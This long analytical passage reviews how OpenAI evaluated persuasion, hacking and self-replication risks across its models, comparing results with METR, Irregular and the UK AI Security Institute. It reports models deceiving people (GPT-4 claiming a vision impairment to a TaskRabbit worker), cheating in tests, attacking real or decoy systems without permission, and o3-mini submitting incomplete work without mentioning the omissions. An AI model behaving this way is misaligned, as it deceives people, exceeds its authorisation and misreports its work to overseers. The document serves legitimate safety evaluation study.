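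The second reason is a weaker argument against testing. Defences against biological weapons also need action by society, and in the same document OpenAI calls for better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Yet OpenAI still tests whether its models could help someone make such a weapon.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies:

- Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views.
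- Its usage rules ban political campaigning and lobbying with its tools.
- Its investigators look for misuse, including influence operations, and try to disrupt it.
- It continues to study how models persuade people and form relationships with them, including the effects on emotional well-being.
- It works on standards and state laws for content provenance, meaning records of where an image, video or other item came from.

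These measures may protect people better than a rating did, since they deal with what happens on the platform. But they depend on models refusing requests or investigators noticing a problem. A provenance label can show that AI produced a video but not how convincing it is, and none of the measures commits OpenAI to testing a new model's persuasive ability before release.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence on refusals. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly any request. The finding counts in favour of OpenAI's safeguards on extreme topics, but it concerns the models' willingness to persuade rather than their ability, and someone could use a highly persuasive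 model on an ordinary political question.

The press noticed the change at once. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) states in its headline that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". The word "critical" could mislead readers who know the framework, because Critical is a rating in the framework and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical, or even High, in persuasion. The update removed OpenAI's commitment to check whether its models reached those levels.

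The LessWrong critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called the removal of persuasion the one big change its writer was "definitely not okay with". The writer had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and objected that OpenAI had not even made it a Research Category.

That objection is hard to answer. OpenAI's February comments about personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure seem to describe a risk that needs more study before anyone can measure it, which is what the Research Categories are for. The company put nuclear threats on that list even though it could not fully study them without classified information. The framework still mentions a form of persuasion in its definition of long-range autonomy, which includes successful "social engineering attacks when needed", but this covers a model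 deceiving people in pursuit of another harm, such as a cyberattack, and not a political campaign.

### AI against expert persuaders in 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that o3-mini did not outperform top human writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on how models compare with experts. The June 2026 preprint, later revised, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

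In the first three experiments, people rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The AIs included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research.

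The human side was skilled and well motivated. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A second group was made up of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and a third of professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

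| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The humans matched the AI only when the researchers made it write about 50 words per message and wait about 90 seconds before sending, as the debaters did.

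Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the amount of information the AI provided. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect, while the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

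This may help explain OpenAI's modest results for GPT-4o's voice, because a model that speaks has to deliver information at roughly human speed. It also suggests that rating a single reply, as in ChangeMyView, misses much of what makes a model persuasive over a whole conversation.

The fourth experiment used real money. People received a £1 bonus, talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then donate any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The experiment provides far better evidence about financial persuasion than MakeMePay does, though giving a small windfall to a respected charity is very different from falling for a fraud.

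Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

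The participants had also volunteered for a paid study, and most people will not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said of earlier experiments that nobody knows how often people would choose to have such long, detailed conversations outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues add that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

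These results therefore don't refute OpenAI's argument about severity, since a shift of about two points after ten months is far less severe than thousands of deaths. But they would have made it hard to keep persuasion at Medium, the beta framework's level for typical human writing. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people responsible for auditing it. OpenAI lists undermining safeguards, including by deception, as a Research Category, so it has a reason to study persuasion even if it never again treats political influence as a catastrophic risk.

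## Cybersecurity tests

Hacking ability is easier to score than persuasion, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. OpenAI began with puzzles with known answers. By September 2026, its experts were testing whether a model could break into real, well-protected software. By then, the company's highest cybersecurity rating for a model had risen from Low to Critical in just over two years.

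### Capture-the-flag exercises

A capture-the-flag exercise is a hacking puzzle. Its designer builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of text (the "flag") that only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read. Producing the right string solves the exercise, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. OpenAI took its exercises from public competitions for human hackers, and an in-house expert sorted them into high-school, college and professional tiers.

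In August 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 exercises covering web applications, cryptography, remote exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The model had a Linux computer with standard security tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and ten attempts at each exercise. It solved 19% of the high-school exercises but almost none of the harder ones. Its first approaches were often reasonable, but when they failed, it often didn't try a different one. It also sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window, the most text it can process at once.

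Such scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 56% in 16. Counting any success makes sense in a safety test, since an attacker can also try again. But a model's attempts are not really independent. If it lacks the key insight, it will probably fail the tenth time for the same reason as the first. GPT-4o solved none of the college-level exercises in ten attempts at each.

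### From GPT-4o to the Codex models

Scores rose once OpenAI began training models to reason. In December 2024, o1 solved 13% of the college-level exercises, and deep research reached a Medium rating two months later. OpenAI kept changing the tests, so its scores over time aren't directly comparable. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI added simulated networks for o3 in April 2025, replaced trivial and outdated exercises for ChatGPT agent in July, and added more networks for GPT-5 in August. None of these models reached a High rating in cybersecurity.

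OpenAI's Codex models, built for programming, came closer to the High threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and expected the rapid gains to continue. It gave the same rating to GPT-5.2-Codex, which did better on capture-the-flag exercises than any earlier OpenAI model. According to VentureBeat, the company attributed that result to compaction, a technique for condensing earlier work so that a model can continue a task beyond its context window. Running out of context was one of the problems that had limited GPT-4o.

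By February 2026 OpenAI was reporting results only for the professional tier. GPT-5.3-Codex made 16 attempts at each exercise, and its score was the percentage of exercises it solved at least once in 12 attempts, calculated "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). This wording is unclear, but if OpenAI picked the most favourable 12 of the 16 attempts, a single success among the 16 would have been enough for an exercise to count as solved. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex.

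Such exercises stop distinguishing between strong models partly because each model gets repeated attempts. Suppose one model solves an exercise 30% of the time and another solves it 60% of the time. With 12 independent attempts, the first has a 98.6% chance of at least one success and the second has a chance of almost 100%. Their scores are nearly identical even though the second model is twice as likely to succeed on any single attempt.

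The exercises also leave out much of a real attack. As OpenAI acknowledged, they test isolated skills along a route their designer planned. A real attacker has to decide what to attack, connect many steps and adapt when something goes wrong. Harder exercises of this kind would have had the same limitation.

### Known flaws and simulated networks

OpenAI used two other kinds of test alongside the puzzles. **CVE-Bench** is a public benchmark built from real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI gave the model a general description of its task but not the application's source code or a description of the flaw. It ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest. The score was the average success rate over three attempts, so one success didn't make up for failures on the other attempts. OpenAI wanted to measure consistency because repeated failures cost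 an attacker money and may alert defenders.

**Cyber Range** is OpenAI's own set of simulated computer networks. The model receives a broad objective and has to plan an attack, find weaknesses on several machines and use each success to reach the next. OpenAI gave the model 16 trials at each scenario and counted the scenario as passed if any trial succeeded. A model that scores 80% has therefore passed 80% of the scenarios, but its success rate on a single attempt may be lower.

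OpenAI listed limits of both tests. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and flaws in these matter less for severe attacks than flaws in operating systems. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. They also had less clutter than real networks, which made the right path easier to find.

### The High rating of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, the first time it had applied that rating. A model meets the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

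OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested exploit-finding with capture-the-flag exercises, automation with Cyber Range, and consistency with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three. OpenAI considered this necessary for a High rating, but not proof that a model deserved one.

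| Model | Cyber Range scenarios passed (of 15) | CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | Not stated | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not stated | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 87% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 90% | High |

GPT-5.2 Thinking has no result for four newly added scenarios, and its published pass rate of 47% counts them as failures.

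Cyber Range provides the best evidence of a real advance. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. In one, it had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of that program and work out its weakness, which earlier models had managed only with explicit hints. GPT-5.3-Codex failed one scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed, but OpenAI had closed an unintended way into that scenario between the two tests.

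The evidence on consistency is much weaker. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the High level because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was the test for consistency. But the two models' scores on it differ by only three percentage points. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found little progress from the GPT-5.2 models to GPT-5.3-Codex. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and measured average success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53% in the same categories, although Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage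 attacks. In its *Model Evaluation*, Irregular called the model "materially similar" to the two GPT-5.2 models and described the High classification as a conservative position for its release.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card supports only the claim that OpenAI's tests could no longer rule out high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), that called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Readers could reasonably have taken this to mean that OpenAI had established the capability.

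The precaution was still sensible. OpenAI had committed to reassessing once a model passed all three tests, and this model did. Waiting for proof would have required a test against defended networks, which OpenAI did not yet have. But the rating also made the existing tests much less useful, because passing them would not show how close a later model was to Critical.

### Harder tests for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal results and the views of experts. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company believed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

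The framework sets out two ways a model can reach Critical. One requires the model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, and OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities closely follows that requirement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, dropped the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench as saturated. Most of the replacements use flaws in real software. **ExploitBench**, for example, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. It has five attempts and earns partial credit for intermediate steps.

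Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. But its training data may have included material about the older flaws used in the test. In one case, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it recalled from training.

OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also found and exploited two unreported flaws, which is much stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score because it can't have memorised them.

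**ExploitGym** has a similar aim but is much larger, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face in July. It gives no partial credit, and an automated judge checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. OpenAI ran the test offline, partly to give the model fewer ways out of the test environment. Astra again did better than Sol.

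In **SEC-Bench Pro**, models look for 183 confirmed flaws in two JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader couldn't reliably determine whether a model had found the right flaw, so it replaced the grader with an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant code stops the attack. The earlier results for Sol relied on the public grader.

The table shows the tests for which the card gives figures for both models. Irregular ran the last two.

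| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Analyse 262 programs without source code, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those used to contain models | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete 10 long, multi-stage attacks | 6 | 9 |

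Astra leads by a wide margin on every test, but two of the new benchmarks are already saturated, as the old ones were when they were dropped. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and more than 99% on SRE-Bench, which leaves a successor little or no room to improve. FrontierCyber leaves more room, since Astra failed 140 of its challenges.

GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges in February, while Astra solved nine of ten at least once in September. Astra's average success rate was 59%, so it was still far from reliable. The ability to avoid detection seems to have improved much less. In that category of Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 53%, though the two models may not have faced the same set.

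### Does Astra meet the Critical definition?

None of the benchmarks tests the Critical definition directly, because they use known flaws, which already have fixes, or simulated networks, which aren't critical systems. OpenAI came closest in trials where its own experts gave Astra the source code of widely used, well-protected software and asked it to find flaws and use them to break in. The targets included a browser and an operating system kernel. Astra could search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but could not suggest ideas or steer its research.

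Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the product names.

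These trials are the most important evidence for the rating because the model found new flaws in real products with no technical guidance. The experts' mistake about the browser also shows how much a result depends on the test's setup, since OpenAI would have overstated the result if nobody had checked which defences were switched on.

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the definition. Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw would let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's largest gain over Sol was on FrontierCyber. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

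Both sets of results can be right, because the targets differed and a model with dozens of helpers and more than a day to work may succeed where one with less help and time fails. OpenAI has not named its targets, so outsiders can't check whether Irregular would have counted them as fully hardened.

The definition also requires success against "many" such systems, and OpenAI didn't explain how many it considered enough. It named two types of target in its own trials, and Irregular's successes were against weaker configurations. OpenAI was also applying a framework that, two weeks earlier, it had announced it was rewriting. The published evidence makes a Critical rating plausible but doesn't quite establish it. Still, the evidence is much stronger than it was in February for GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI had benchmark scores but no confirmed ability. In September it had working attacks on current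 software.

Most customers did not receive the abilities that these tests measured. OpenAI said the scores in its announcement reflected Astra with Daybreak Blue, a special level of access for defenders, rather than the default product. It planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised hacking model, on 5 November 2026. CNA reported that the model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised work such as testing a client's defences, and that OpenAI planned to give all the programme's approved customers access within weeks. OpenAI rated the model Critical, whereas it had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High.

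The company said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. It said the model had also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla's classification gives the Firefox claim some outside support, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

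These numbers are more relevant to the word "many" than Astra's trials were, at least for the number of flaws. However, they come from two pieces of software, and researchers were using the model, whereas the Critical definition concerns what a model can do without human intervention. The numbers show how productive experts can be with GPT-6 Cyber, but don't by themselves show what it would achieve alone.

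OpenAI's commercial interest in the result had also changed from earlier years. A dangerous-capability finding for GPT-4o would only have made the model harder to sell, but a Critical rating can also help sell a product to security professionals because it suggests the product is capable. This incentive is a reason to want outside tests, though it doesn't make the rating wrong.

### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

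The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of the same models. Like OpenAI, it found that they improved quickly and that its shorter tasks became too easy for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend too.

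GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Each of the six would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time. AISI could then no longer calculate a meaningful time for the best models, so it kept the limit to compare them, knowing that the limit understated what they could do.

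AISI also uses simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", an attacker who has already gained entry must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's Cyber Range requires only one success in 16 trials, so this result would count as a pass, the same as succeeding every time. Reporting the success rate, as AISI does, is more useful because readers can see how often an attack would fail.

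Neither organisation's simulated networks had active defenders. AISI concluded that its results could not show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems, and said it was adding defences to its tests. The browser and the operating system in OpenAI's trials did have their normal protections, but nobody was watching for the attack there either.

Both organisations' findings depend on how much computing power a test allows. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens on its networks and found that recent models would probably improve further with more. It later reported that raising such limits changes how fast the leading models appear to advance. The same model could therefore stay below a threshold under a low token limit and cross it under a higher one.

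AISI and OpenAI also agree that models often try routes the testers did not intend. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI had seen something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, which finished two scenarios using secrets it found after the test's logging system exposed them by mistake. OpenAI repaired the flaw and called the behaviour "realistic but unintended tradecraft". Such a success is hard to score because it may not show the skill the scenario was designed to test, even though a real attacker would use the same opening.

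Models sometimes go outside the test environment when they take an unintended route to a solution. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber-misuse filters switched off, took the other two.

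The results conflict most clearly on whether Astra behaves better than its predecessors. OpenAI placed decoy targets around some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it got stuck. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach victims by tampering with software they rely on.

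The two tests used different kinds of tempting targets, so Astra may have learned to leave one kind alone without learning a general rule. Astra's greater skill could also explain part of AISI's result, if earlier models made similar attempts but got less far. OpenAI had designed its test around the Hugging Face break-in, the failure it was working hardest to prevent. Nineteen days before AISI's report, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

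## Tests of autonomous replication and resource acquisition

A model that could copy itself onto new computers and pay for them would be hard to switch off, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running. OpenAI calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), and rated it under model autonomy until April 2025. OpenAI has published no test in which a model attempts the whole process. Testers break it into smaller tasks, and their conclusions about the whole ability depend heavily on how they combine the results.

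### The parts of replication

To replicate, a model first needs money or computing power. It then has to obtain a copy of a model, either by taking its own weights or by downloading an open-source model, and get it running. It has to keep the copy running when bills come due or the software crashes, and find another way to host it if a provider closes its account.

Some of these parts are much harder than others. Starting an open-source model on a rented server is ordinary system administration, and the instructions are public. Stealing weights from an AI company requires defeating professional security. Renting a server may require an identity document and a payment card, which programming skill alone cannot provide. Survival is hard to test because a copy that runs for an hour may not last a month.

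Testers keep the parts separate for safety, because a full test would let a model earn money and spread across the real internet, which is what they want to prevent. Separate tasks are also more informative, because a model that fails a long task scores zero whether it stopped at the first step or the last. OpenAI therefore adds partial versions, which offer hints or cover a single step. If a model succeeds only after a hint about which tool to use, it probably had the skill to do the task but failed to identify the right tool on its own.

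### ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4

OpenAI published the first results of this kind in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023. ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, put early versions of GPT-4 into a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The program ran on a cloud computer, with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model. ARC Evals wanted to know whether the program could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

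The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, phishing a particular person, hiding traces of activity on a server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. ARC Evals concluded from these preliminary experiments that the model was ineffective at replicating on its own.

The TaskRabbit task produced the best-known episode. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode shows that GPT-4 could persuade a worker to solve a CAPTCHA while a researcher operated the browser for it, but not how often this would work.

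ARC Evals had not fine-tuned the model for the tasks or tested the version that OpenAI released. According to the system card, a reliable judgement would require both steps.

### GPT-4o's 100 failures

OpenAI ran its own tests for GPT-4o in August 2024 and described two main tasks. In one, the model had to build an authenticated proxy for the OpenAI API, the service through which programs use OpenAI's models. Such a proxy passes on requests from anyone with the right password. OpenAI classed this task as simple software engineering "in service of fraud", presumably because a criminal could use such a proxy to resell access. In the other, the model got access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and had to load an open-source language model there so that other programs could use it. Several simplified versions gave hints or covered only part of a task.

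GPT-4o completed none of the full tasks in 100 trials. It completed individual steps in most attempts, such as creating the keys for a secure connection or logging in to a virtual machine. But it often spent a long time on simple mistakes, such as using an API incorrectly or relying on something that did not exist.

A few attempts passed the automated grader, but OpenAI staff read them and found that the model had not done the task, so OpenAI reported a success rate of zero. In one attempt, the model had started a web server that accepted requests in the right format, but no language model was producing the answers.

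Zero successes in 100 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, if the trials were independent and equally hard. That would matter for replication, because a model that can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The tasks also omitted an important difficulty of real replication, because OpenAI supplied the cloud account and the model did not have to acquire the computing power it used.

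### How good steps add up to a failed task

Suppose a replication task has 20 steps, and a model completes each step 80% of the time. It would score 80% on a test of the separate steps, but its chance of completing all 20 in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. In 100 trials of the whole task, there is a 31% chance that it would never succeed.

| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
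| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

The second column rises slowly and then very quickly, so a model can look harmless on the full task when it is only a modest improvement away from succeeding a third of the time. Partial scores therefore give better early warning, and a developer who publishes only the full-task result gives outsiders little notice.

Real steps are not independent, so the calculation can underestimate or overestimate a model's chance of finishing the task. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish more often than the table suggests. But a model that always completes 19 of the 20 steps and can never pass an identity check has an average of 95% and no chance of finishing. An average over steps cannot distinguish this model from one that occasionally fails at each step.

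### From o1 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI kept the suite for its reasoning models but changed some of the tasks between models. For o1, it included web browser tasks developed with a partner called Ranger. It removed one of these for o3-mini because of problems with execution time, and another for deep research. Average scores from different system cards are therefore not strictly comparable, since removing a difficult or broken task can raise the average without any change in the model.

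In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI published the instructions for one main task. The model had to set up Mistral 7B, a small open-source language model, inside a Docker container (a self-contained package for running software) and make it accept requests at a given address in the same format as OpenAI's API. The test environment already provided the network and a machine with a graphics processor, so, as with GPT-4o, the task tested whether the model could install a language model but not whether it could obtain a machine to run it on.

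o3-mini had the highest success rate of any model on several smaller tasks, including producing text with GPT-2, creating a Bitcoin wallet and finding an API key. These are weak evidence of an ability to acquire resources. A new Bitcoin wallet is empty, and creating one takes a few lines of code. The earlier o1-preview still had the best overall score.

On two of the main tasks, the API proxy and the model server, o3-mini occasionally passed the automated grader. OpenAI inspected every passing attempt and found that the model had left major parts undone and that its output did not mention the omissions. In several attempts, it had used an easier model instead of Mistral 7B. OpenAI did not count any of these attempts as passes and wrote that leading models still could not consistently complete the full tasks.

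The suite had little visible influence on the autonomy rating. OpenAI raised o3-mini to Medium because of its score on a software engineering benchmark. It gave deep research the same rating for the same reason, even though it also reported a "significant uplift" over o1 and o3-mini on the replication subtasks. OpenAI had written the tasks itself and never published them, so deep research was unlikely to find the answers online, and giving it a browser made no apparent difference.

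Two days later, in the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported an overall score of 40% for GPT-4.5 and said this was 38% below deep research. If it meant percentage points, as it did when comparing the two models' coding scores in the same card, deep research had scored about 78%.

| Model | Full tasks | Partial tasks or overall score | Autonomy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% in 100 trials | Completed some steps | Low |
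| o3-mini | No passes accepted | Best on several smaller tasks | Medium |
| Deep research | Not stated separately | About 78% overall | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Not stated separately | 40% overall | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini | Suite not reported | Suite not reported | No longer rated |

The rise from zero to 78% in six months is probably less alarming than it looks, because the two figures seem to measure different things. GPT-4o scored zero on complete tasks, while the later percentages appear to average results across the suite, where easier subtasks can raise the score. OpenAI said it had read successful attempts by GPT-4o and o3-mini, but did not mention doing so for deep research or GPT-4.5, so some of the 78% may be work that only looked finished.

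GPT-4.5 scored 25% before safety mitigations, 15 points lower than after them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests should not make it better at configuring servers, so the difference probably reflects chance or some other change between the two versions. Score gaps between different models could have similar causes, so such comparisons require caution.

The suite also left out much of what replication requires. None of the tasks that OpenAI named involved earning money, passing an identity check or keeping a copy running while someone tried to stop it. A perfect score would have shown that a model could install software for running another model, which is necessary for replication but far from sufficient.

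### The move to a Research Category

In April 2025, OpenAI made ARA a Research Category and defined it more fully than before, as a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether the model follows a person's instructions or acts on its own initiative. It excludes anything a model achieves by using an ability that OpenAI tracks in another category, so a model that spread by hacking into servers would fall under cybersecurity.

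OpenAI explained that the threat models for ARA, its accounts of how the ability would lead to severe harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature" for a Tracked Category, but that ARA could qualify later. This reasoning has some merit, because copying software does not itself injure anyone, and a model that replicated and made a little money writing advertisements would be a nuisance but not a catastrophe. To set a threshold, OpenAI would need to know what such a model could do next and how many copies would make it dangerous.

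The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejected this reasoning. It argued that it was "very clearly not true" that the risk was too immature to track, because models were becoming more autonomous so quickly. It also objected to the underlying principle that OpenAI would defend only against dangers it could describe in detail, and considered this approach doomed for a system that might find a route nobody had described. It regarded profitable replication in the wild, which the beta framework had rated Critical, as an emergency in itself.

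Other readers liked the change. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that adding the Research Categories "seems good", and Fortune (2025) reported praise for OpenAI's stronger emphasis on autonomous replication. The new framework discusses ARA by name and separates it from other kinds of autonomy, which makes the idea clearer, but the obligations attached to it became weaker.

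Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for ARA, so no ARA result would now automatically block a release. The only response it lists is to make ARA a Tracked Category, and it does not specify what result would lead to that. OpenAI's promise to publish its evaluations for major releases covers only the Tracked Categories, so it has committed to publishing at most a summary for ARA.

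The card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under version 2, already has no results from the replication suite. OpenAI instead reported tests of software engineering and AI research, under the heading of self-improvement. These tests do not show whether a model can set itself up on a new server, though the abilities they measure may be more urgent to track.

The strongest complaint is about this omission rather than the label. OpenAI had a working set of tests, and a recent model had done far better on them than its predecessors. The company said in its announcement that it was working on threat models and "advanced capability evaluations" for the Research Categories. The new framework did not prevent it from publishing the old scores in the meantime, and immature threat models are a better reason to keep collecting evidence than to stop reporting it.

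### Measurements by METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR continued to test OpenAI's models, but on general autonomy more than on replication itself. For GPT-4o, it used 77 tasks from 30 families, covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use. OpenAI described the tasks as prerequisites for dangers such as a model spreading itself or speeding up AI research. METR gave people the same tasks with different time limits to express a model's ability in terms of human working time.

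METR later summarized its results as a single figure, the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR put GPT-4.5 at around 30 minutes in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI reported about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, though METR had updated its tasks and warned against direct comparison with earlier work. In August, METR put GPT-5 at roughly two and a quarter hours. It also specifically considered the danger of "rogue replication" and judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way.

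A time horizon helps with the problem in the 20-step example, because a long task requires a model to string many steps together. But the tasks mostly resemble skilled office work on a computer, so the time horizon measures only part of what replication requires. A model could have a horizon of many hours and still be unable to open a bank account, or it could find a shortcut to replication that takes very little time.

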